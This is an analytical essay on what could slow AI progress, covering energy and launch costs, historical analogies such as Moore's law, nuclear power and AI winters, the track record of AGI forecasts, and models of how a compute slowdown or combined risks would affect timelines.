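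If a complete orbital data center weighed 20 kilograms for each kilowatt of power, a one-gigawatt system would weigh 20,000 tonnes. Launching it would cost $30 billion at $1,500 a kilogram, roughly the list price for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. The electricity it saved over five years would be worth only about $4.4 billion. Google thinks launch prices could fall below $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s. At $200, the launch would cost $4 billion, so the electricity savings would barely cover it, and broken chips would still be hard to repair. Orbital data centers make more sense as a way to avoid permits and local opposition than as a source of cheap power, and they are unlikely to supply much computing before 2030.

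### How far chips are from the physical minimum

The laws of physics also set a minimum energy for computing. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

With cooling included, a GB300 uses about 8.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one 16-bit operation, enough to erase 300 million bits at Landauer's minimum. If an operation must erase about a thousand bits, efficiency could still improve 300,000-fold, which would take 37 years at 40% a year.

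Ordinary transistors will reach their own limits sooner, because they lose energy through leakage and in the wires between them. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates a maximum of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. The GB300 chip itself performs about 10¹³, so efficiency could still rise more than 400-fold, which would take 18 years at the recent pace. Engineering problems could slow the improvement long before then, but the physical limit is not holding AI back in 2026.

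The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) estimated that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match it, but considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. At 10¹⁵, the brain would perform about 40 times as many operations per joule as Nvidia's GB300 chip. At 10¹⁷ the ratio would be about 4,000, and at 10¹³ the chip would already be more efficient than the brain.

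The difference in learning is much larger. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, which a one-gigawatt site uses in 13 seconds. A 100-day training run at that site would use as much energy as 685,000 people's brains do while growing up. This comparison overstates the brain's efficiency, because some of its learning was done in advance by evolution. Nobody knows how to build a machine that learns as efficiently as a brain, but superhuman AI may not need one. A gigawatt is enough to power 50 million brains, so a one-gigawatt machine that was a thousand times less efficient at thinking than a brain could still do the work of 50,000 people.

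## What earlier technologies show

Many technologies have levelled off far from any physical limit, while others have kept improving for decades even though each step cost more than the last. Comparing them with AI can help distinguish lasting brakes from temporary ones.

### Moore's law

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. People found new uses for each generation of chips, and the resulting demand funded this progress. Chipmakers also made the trend a shared target. From the 1990s they published joint roadmaps, so a company that made lenses or chemicals knew several years ahead what its customers would need.

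The main brake was that each doubling of chip density took more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides the combined research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers it could pay for. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while density kept growing by about 35% a year. Counting relevant research more strictly gives an 8-fold rise. Counting only Intel and AMD gives a 352-fold rise, but much of that reflects Intel's own growth, since it did just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

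These figures fit a model in which research gets about 0.19% harder with each 1% rise in density. In that model, if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, chips would have become about a thousand times denser by 2014, instead of about three million times. Each doubling would by then have taken nearly eight years.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that it is unsurprising for the next doubling to take more work than the first, since chips were already 32 million times as dense as in 1970. The objection is fair, and the returns to chip research were high. By the measure Forethought applied to AI software, the return was about 5 (35% divided by the 6.8% yearly growth in effort), far above the threshold of one. If denser chips had supplied research effort in proportion to their density, Moore's law would have accelerated. It stayed steady because people did most of the research, and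 their number grew slowly.

AI closely resembles this case, but AI companies are using up their room for growth much faster, which is worrying. Chip companies took 43 years to raise their research effort 18-fold. If the four big technology companies kept raising their capital spending by the 77% planned for 2026, it would grow that much in five years. Capital spending and research effort aren't the same thing, but the difference in pace is clear.

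### Electric motors in factories

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron shafts that ran along the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the whole network turned all day even when workers were using only a few machines, and that a breakdown could stop the entire factory. Electric motors first drove factory machinery around 1883. Clothing makers and printers wanted them because they were clean and ran at a steady speed. Most early motors just replaced steam engines, and in textile mills one large motor could drive more than a thousand looms.

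Steam engines still supplied about 80% of the power for factory machinery in 1900. By 1929, electric motors supplied 78%.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the delay mainly to old factories that still worked well enough to keep. Electricity was also expensive until around the First World War, when large power stations and regional networks lowered its price. When investment boomed in the 1920s, companies built new factories with a motor on each machine. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, usually on one floor, and stop one section without stopping the rest.

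For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to labour and capital. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. Electricity was only part of the cause. The end of mass immigration from Europe had raised industrial wages by 50 to 70% over a decade, relative to other prices, and employers became more careful about whom they hired and kept.

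*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used this history to explain why computers had raised productivity so little. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same comparison for firms that have to reorganise before they benefit from AI. A new firm that builds its work around AI agents from the start resembles a 1920s factory, and doesn't have to wait for old equipment to wear out. The comparison is much weaker for AI laboratories, because AI can help design its successors, which electric motors couldn't do.

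### Airliner speed

The DC-3, a propeller airliner of 1936, cruised at about 200 miles an hour, and the Boeing 707 jet of 1958 at about 600. Today's Boeing 787 is slightly slower than the 707. If speeds had kept tripling every 22 years, airliners would now travel at almost 18,000 miles an hour.

Passengers wanted speed, and military work on jet engines made it possible. But drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so going faster takes much more fuel. Concorde, which carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976, burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a jumbo jet with four times as many people on board. Its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over land. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes and retired the last in 2003.

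Passengers also gained less than the flight times suggest. Concorde cut a seven-hour crossing to three and a half hours, but a traveller who spent another four hours getting to and from airports and waiting in them saved about a third of the total journey time. Most people preferred a cheaper ticket, so manufacturers worked on fuel use and range instead of speed, and the plateau has lasted almost seventy years.

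AI could level off as airliner speeds did if customers came to care more about price than ability. The comparison is limited, though, because a faster airliner flies to the same airports, while a more capable model can do work that no earlier model could.

### Nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Governments paid for the early research on nuclear power, and for a while the industry grew very fast. World capacity rose from 7 gigawatts in 1965 to 20 in 1970, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, which expected nearly 250 by 1980.

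Forecasts for later years were further off. World nuclear capacity was 343 gigawatts at the end of the 1990s, less than a tenth of what the agency had predicted in 1974, according to edie's *Nuclear power no longer competitive*. The US Energy Department expected the United States to have 1,200 gigawatts by 2000, but the country had 98, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

Cost was nuclear power's largest problem. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 50 years of US data. According to MIT News, it found that repeating an existing design cost more than building it the first time. Van Doren notes in *Nuclear Power*, a review of the study, that plant costs more than doubled with each doubling of total US capacity. Even if costs had only doubled each time, a plant built after four doublings would cost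 16 times as much as the first.

Regulators added some of this cost by changing safety rules while plants were being built, especially after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The IAEA acknowledged that after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, public opposition also held back types of reactor other than Chernobyl's.

Electricity demand also fell short of forecasts. French planners in 1973 expected their country to use 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, but it used 430, according to Global Chance. Some countries cancelled reactors, and US nuclear capacity has hardly changed since about 1990. But the French state utility didn't abandon a single order and ended up with too many reactors. A determined government could therefore keep building despite weak demand, if it was willing to pay for the excess capacity.

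Unlike reactors, which became more expensive, a given level of AI ability has so far become cheaper every year. Data centres are more like reactors than models are, since each one needs its own site and local permission. The closest parallel may be political. A serious accident at one reactor led to stricter rules for reactors elsewhere, and an AI disaster could lead to stricter rules for every laboratory.

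### Railways and telecom cables

British investors put large sums into railways in the 1840s, after the first lines had paid good dividends. Spending on construction peaked in 1847 at about 7% of national income, roughly three times the share of US GDP that the four big technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Yet the network almost tripled in length between 1844 and 1850, because companies finished many of the lines they had started.

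The telecom boom of the late 1990s rested partly on executives' false claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. It was actually doubling about once a year. Companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time. WorldCom, one of the largest, went bankrupt in 2002, and the Nasdaq share index took 15 years to regain its peak of March 2000. Traffic kept growing throughout, and the spare cable later carried streaming video cheaply.

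In both booms, investment fell for several years while use of the networks grew. An AI bust might leave less behind, because chips age quickly, while rails and cables last for decades. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a five-year-old chip needs about five times as much electricity as a new one for the same work. But electricity is only about 9% of the cost of buying and running a new chip, so running the old one would still cost about half as much for the same work. Old chips would remain useful wherever power wasn't scarce.

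### AI winters

AI research has lost much of its funding twice, roughly from 1974 to 1980 and again from 1987 to 1993, in periods historians call AI winters. The early money came mostly from governments that hoped for quick results, such as automatic translation of Russian. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater expense than humans, and most funding for machine translation ended.

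In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI programs worked on toy problems but failed on real ones, because the number of possibilities grows too fast. A program that considers ten options at each step faces 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and 10 billion sequences of ten steps. After Lighthill's report, the government cut its support for AI research.

Companies led the next boom by buying expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had written after interviewing specialists. They often bought special computers to run these systems. The rules were expensive to keep up to date, and by 1987 ordinary computers could do the same work for less.

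Research slowed in these winters but didn't stop. In 1986, between the two, researchers popularised backpropagation, the method that companies still use to train neural networks. Chips kept improving for reasons unrelated to AI, so by the time funding returned, researchers could run programs that had been impractical before. Chips would improve less during a winter today, because spending on AI now funds much of their progress.

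Today's laboratories also receive tens of billions of dollars a year from customers, which their predecessors did not. Even if investors lost confidence, funding would probably not fall as far as it did for those predecessors.

### Charts of accelerating progress

Kurzweil and others look at the overall curve of progress rather than at single technologies. The philosopher of science Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, objects that this curve is misleading. A popular chart shows productivity rising slowly from the dawn of humanity until about 1750, then almost vertically. Nordmann attributes the sharp rise to capitalism, which created new markets and divided labour ever more finely. He doesn't accept economic growth as a measure of technological progress.

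Drawing such charts on linear axes adds to the effect. Anything that grows by a steady 2% a year seems to take off near the end, because half of its final height comes from the last 35 years. The take-off would look just as sudden if the chart had ended a century earlier.

Nordmann doubts that progress has accelerated at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80% in her lifetime. He was born in 1956 and thinks he has seen less change, apart from computers. One reader replied that such a comparison depends on the choice of inventions.

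Nordmann also warned against extending Moore's law to other fields. People could send 2 bits a minute from brain to computer in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts concluded that brain-computer links would match speech by 2020. He called this mindless extrapolation, because sending each bit took so much concentration. The enthusiasts were too optimistic, but closer than Nordmann expected. In 2023, two American teams reported brain implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of normal speech.

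### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, reads the long curve as a series of steps. In each era, or growth mode, the world economy doubles at a steady rate until a much faster mode takes over. Hanson combines an old mode x and a new mode y with the formula

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a),

where a large value of a makes the change abrupt and a value near zero makes it gradual. He estimates 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which grew up alongside farming.

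| Mode | Time for world output to double | Doublings in this mode | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 8.9 | |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 | About 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 | About 140-fold |

The world economy doubles about every 15 years. In Hanson's model, the transition to industry is still unfinished, and output would eventually double every 6.3 years. If another jump in the growth rate of similar size followed, output would double every one to two weeks.

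Hanson doesn't claim to know that this will happen. He retold the argument in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in IEEE Spectrum. There he suggested that the cause would have to be machines that replace human labour, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. The article's opening says that he expects such a change, but he wrote on his blog that this was a bit too bold and that his draft had said "may".

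The size of the jump depends heavily on the model. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which matched the data almost as well as his preferred model, with an average error of 1.8% rather than 1.7%. This simpler model splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps, and the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. When he used only data up to 1900, it predicted a 35-fold rise in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted a 22-fold rise.

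The timing of the next growth mode is no more certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming, that mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

Hanson's work draws on only two past jumps in the growth rate, and the evidence for the first is thin because all the data before 10,000 BC rest on two estimates of the human population. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same history could also reflect continuous acceleration, in which case there are no separate growth modes. Hanson's work gives a reason not to treat today's growth rate as permanent, but it can't predict when the next change will come or how fast it will be.

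### Which brakes stopped a technology

| Technology | Main brake | How long it lasted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | Harder research | The whole period | More researchers made up for it |
| Factory motors | Old factories and costly electricity | About four decades | Delay, then a surge |
| Airliner speed | Fuel, noise and fares | Almost 70 years so far | Stopped |
| US nuclear power | Rising costs, rules and weak demand | More than 30 years so far | Stopped growing |
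| Railways and telecom cables | Investors' losses | Several years | The networks kept growing in use |
| AI research | Disappointed funders | About six years, twice | Delay |

Speed and nuclear capacity stopped rising when the next improvement cost more than people would pay for it, and waiting didn't make it cheaper. Chip research kept getting harder too, but chipmakers could afford enough extra researchers to make up for it. The other brakes weakened with time, as old factories wore out or investors forgot their losses. Judging by these cases, a queue for a grid connection is likely to delay AI progress rather than stop it, because more equipment and power lines can shorten the queue. A lasting plateau would be more likely if each gain in ability cost far more than the last and customers had little use for it.

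But this pattern comes from a few famous cases, not a random sample. People can cite Concorde and nuclear power to argue that AI will level off, or chips and electric motors to argue that it will keep advancing. Even if we count railways and telecom cables separately and treat all seven cases as a random sample, two stoppages out of seven would be compatible with a true stoppage rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%.

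The choice of measure affects the conclusion as much as the choice of technology does. Airliners stopped getting faster, but the number of passengers grew roughly fortyfold between 1960 and 2019, so aviation looks like a success with no plateau if it is judged by passengers.

The judgment also depends on when it is made. An observer in 1900 could have dismissed the electric motor in factories, and one in 1995 could have dismissed neural networks. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) describes how enthusiasts see a technology's distant future clearly but overlook the obstacles just ahead, and how critics then dismiss it as hype when the early promises fail. Nuclear power may yet move to the other side of the table if someone finds a way to build reactors cheaply.

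## Forecasts, and how to weigh the forces behind them

People who forecast AI have made both mistakes David describes. Enthusiasts have named dates that passed without the promised machines, and in the past two years most forecasters, including some enthusiasts, have underestimated progress.

### How past forecasts have done

Henry Adams's deadline of 2025 has passed without progress accelerating to infinity. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so the period he forecast has not yet ended. Kurzweil expects AI to match human intelligence in 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045.

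In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Both experts and non-experts most often expected it 15 to 25 years after making the prediction, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

Recent forecasts, by contrast, have moved earlier. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, AI researchers saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. In its 2023 survey, that date was 2047. According to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the forecasting site Metaculus went from about 50 years away in 2020 to the year 2033 by early 2026.

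Even these earlier dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. The first three rows below come from Todd's article, and the others from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

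| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Median AI researcher in December 2024: AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026 | Too slow, if the proof holds |
| Todd in August 2025: AI will score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic will have a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
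| Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher: AI will make radiologists obsolete by 2021 | It didn't | Too fast |
| Dario Amodei: AI will write 90% of code by 2025 | It didn't | Too fast |
| Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | It wasn't | Too fast |

Mathematicians haven't finished checking OpenAI's proof. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have since proved another famous conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, in the proof-checking language Lean. If that result stands, the researchers' median was wrong by almost three decades.

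AI Forecast Ledger lists only one success among five settled forecasts, but it deliberately covers the loudest ones, so the sample isn't fair. Amodei was wrong mainly about timing, at least at his own company, where AI wrote over 80% of approved code by May 2026. Todd suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months.

Recent forecasts underestimated progress, but that doesn't show that future ones will too. Todd's main error was doubting that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. If other forecasters made the same mistake, that one error could explain the misses on mathematics, programming and revenue, and a single slowdown could make the next set of forecasts overestimate progress.

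Some forecasts are too vague to grade. Sam Altman suggested in 2024 that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days", according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* If "a few" can mean anything from two to five, that is some time between 2030 and 2038. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report grades its own past forecasts. It counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among last year's ten, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. But its new list ends with "AGI 2027" and doesn't define AGI, so Lee asks how anyone will grade that forecast.

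### A forecast that moved both ways

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has one of the better records. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote a year-by-year account of what AI would do until 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got most of it right up to early 2025. He expected American limits on chip exports, and AI's first victories over people at the board game Diplomacy, later than they came. A wave of AI propaganda that he predicted didn't arrive. (The blog's author worked with Kokotajlo on his next forecast, so he isn't a neutral judge.)

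That next forecast was *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In its scenario, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. By February 2026, the team estimated that real progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In August, the team raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It gave the largest AI company a run rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

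The team's dates have changed more than its grades. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that at the start of 2026 the team expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive around 2034. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

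In August, the AI Futures Project published a simple way to estimate this date. Kokotajlo guessed that AI had already doubled programmers' speed, which is a gain of 1 if their speed without AI is 1. An Automated Coder would correspond to a speed of 20, or a gain of 19. If the gain doubles every five months, it would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

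The forecast date depends heavily on both guesses. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would move it up to late 2027. If AI made programmers only 4% faster in August, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same method with five-month doublings gives 2030.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast dates again in November, after METR published its study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, at which point a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. According to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, they also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

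Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of AI experts and superforecasters estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The table compares their answers with those from Metaculus and AI Impacts.

| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | Forecast | Condition | Brakes left out |
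|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers alone are preferable to the best human ones alone | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Long pauses and strict regulation |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals at 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | Experts' median 2050, superforecasters' 2047 | It happens before 2100 | Anything that would prevent it this century |
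| Metaculus, early 2026 | One system passes a long conversation test, exams and programming tests, and assembles a model car | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | None | None |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 | Science continues undisrupted | War, collapse and other disruption of science |

The 2050 date in the second row assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100. The median expert gives that only an 80% chance. Half of that chance falls by 2050, so the overall chance by then is about 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

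The gap between 2027 and 2050 reflects a disagreement about speed, not a difference in definitions. Automating all white-collar work requires at least as much ability as the panel's definition of AGI, though the panel also sets a limit on cost. The panel answered six months before METR's study, and its other forecasts already look slow. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. Claude Mythos Preview reached three hours and six minutes in May 2026, and if that figure doubled every four months, it would pass eight hours before the end of the year.

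Survey forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked the same researchers about automating every occupation instead of every task, their median date was 69 years later, in 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two answers can hardly both be right. Dates this sensitive to wording are weak evidence for any particular decade.

#### What changed in November

METR's figures explain most of the shift at the AI Futures Project. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. AI alone would then multiply the pace by 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. That pace is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. According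 to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

METR was also confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which rules out one ordinary explanation, and it saw no serious bottlenecks ahead. But outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

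Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's findings, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

#### What researchers expect

Interviews show some of the reasoning behind such dates. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading laboratories, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects. They disagreed about what would follow and when. University researchers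 were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the laboratories.

Twenty researchers gave a clear view on whether companies would sell AI that could do AI research. Half expected companies to keep it to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected secrecy often pointed out that chips serving customers can't run research at the same time, so a company short of chips may have to choose between using them to earn revenue and using them for research. Those who expected a release said that companies need revenue to satisfy their investors.

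The sample is small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, but only 25 took part, and ten of them came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews also predate the acceleration that METR found.

### If chip growth slows

Most of these forecasts depend on laboratories continuing to get many more chips every year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what would happen to METR's time horizon if the laboratories didn't.

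In their model, the time horizon H depends on effective compute, which is training compute T multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. If 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then

growth of H = γ × (growth of T + growth of A).

Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and the computing available for experiments, E, is the only input that limits them:

A′ = constant × A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

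Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can stay steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so algorithms settle at a growth rate λ/β times that of computing for experiments. If a laboratory divides its computing between training and experiments in fixed proportions, then

growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454. Combined with an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, this gives a multiplier of about 0.89, so the horizon grows almost as fast as compute. OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025 shows nearly the same pattern.

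They checked γ on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models. For most of these models, they inferred the horizon from other benchmarks instead of measuring it.

The delay estimates are based on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

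| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if the flattening continues | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because AI still has further to go to reach them when the slowdown begins. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If their number kept growing by 60% a year, halving compute growth would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

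The dates in this table are already outdated. They extend a trend in which the horizon doubled every seven months, but Anthropic now puts the doubling time at about four. Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours in spring 2026. At the faster rate, the horizon would reach a month of work (about 167 hours) after about 3.4 more doublings, in mid-2027. AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50% success before OpenAI's projected slowdown began, and the slowdown would delay only longer tasks or higher success rates.

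In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) point out that long-range forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. If the true starting horizon is half the measured one, the forecast is delayed by only one doubling time. They think limits on compute will slow the trend somewhat, but that laboratories will partly compensate by investing more in algorithms.

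Whitfill and colleagues deliberately assume that AI researchers cannot keep progress accelerating without more chips. Their results therefore show how much limits on chips would slow progress under that assumption.

### How much longer a gain would take

Suppose the total computing power of the chips laboratories use grows 4.5-fold each year, while algorithmic efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold a year. Now suppose growth in the chips' total computing power falls to 2.5-fold a year.

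If algorithms keep improving threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. Since equal multiples of effective compute bring equal gains on the ECI, the time for a fixed gain rises by a factor of

(ln 4.5 + ln 3) / (ln 2.5 + ln 3) = 2.60 / 2.01 = 1.29.

If algorithms also depend on chips, as in the model above, their logarithmic growth slows in the same proportion and the factor is

ln 4.5 / ln 2.5 = 1.50 / 0.92 = 1.64.

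| | Growth of effective compute a year | ECI points a year | Time for a gain that used to take two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 13.5-fold | 17.0 | 2 years |
| Algorithms unaffected | 7.5-fold | 13.1 | 2.6 years |
| Algorithms slow in proportion | 4.9-fold | 10.3 | 3.3 years |

A fixed gain thus takes 29% to 64% longer. Faster research could offset the delay. If algorithms improved 5.4-fold a year instead of threefold, effective compute would still grow 13.5-fold a year despite slower growth in chips.

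The same arithmetic allows a rough comparison of this brake with the speed-up at Anthropic. If AI made progress 1.7 times as fast throughout the field, and the chip slowdown then cut progress in both chips and algorithms to 61% of its speed, the two forces would nearly cancel, leaving progress at about 1.04 times its old pace (1.7 × 0.61). If the slowdown didn't affect algorithms, progress would still be about 1.3 times as fast as before (1.7 / 1.29). The comparison applies one company's uncertain figure to every laboratory, but it shows that progress could still be at least as fast as in the past even if chip growth slows.

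### Why the brakes can't simply be added

A reader might give a 20% chance each to a collapse in investment, a severe power shortage and a long government pause before 2030. The chance that at least one will occur depends on how the risks are related. It is 60%, the sum of the three, only if no two can happen together. If the risks are independent, it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If they are completely linked, so that all three occur or none does, it is 20%.

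| How the risks are related | At least one occurs | All three occur |
|---|---|---|
| No two occur together | 60% | 0% |
| Independent | 49% | 0.8% |
| Completely linked in half of cases, independent in the rest | 34% | 10% |
| Completely linked | 20% | 20% |

Linked risks make both an undisturbed path and a severe combined setback more likely. The average number of brakes is 0.6 in every row.

The brakes on AI progress are partly linked. If investors lost confidence, laboratories would buy fewer chips, data-centre builders would lose their loans and researchers would lose their jobs. A serious AI accident could bring voluntary pauses, new laws and local opposition to data centres within a few weeks. Some links instead weaken a brake. An investment collapse would ease a power shortage because companies would need less electricity, and a government that feared losing an AI race might relax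 its permit rules.

The total delay from several obstacles depends on whether they overlap. A one-year government pause and a one-year wait for electrical transformers delay progress by two years if they happen one after the other, but by only one year if they coincide. A company can use a pause to finish its power lines, as OpenAI used its shutdown in September 2026 to rebuild its training environments.

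The drivers need to be weighed with the same care. The AI Futures Project made three estimates of when an Automated Coder would arrive, based on programmers' speed, revenue and time horizons, and got similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat encouraging. But all three rely on the same projection of effective compute, so if that projection is wrong, they will probably all be wrong in the same direction.

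### When one input can replace another

The effect of a shortage depends on whether something else can do the same job. Suppose a laboratory loses half of one of its two equally important inputs. There are three simple possibilities.

| How the inputs combine | Output after the loss | Increase in the other input that would restore output |
|---|---|---|
| They do the same job, so output depends on their sum | 75% | 50% |
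| They multiply, so output is the square root of their product | 71% | 100% |
| Each unit of one needs a unit of the other | 50% | No amount is enough |

Electricity from gas turbines and the grid fits the first row, because a chip runs equally well on either. When a laboratory trains a model, the effects of chips and algorithms multiply, so better algorithms can make up for missing chips. Chips and electricity fit the last row, because a site with 100,000 chips and power for 60,000 can run only 60,000, and buying more chips won't help.

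In the last case, only the scarcest input matters. If a memory shortage and a power shortage would each limit a laboratory to half the computing it wanted, both together would still leave it with half, not a quarter. Ending only one shortage would not give it any more.

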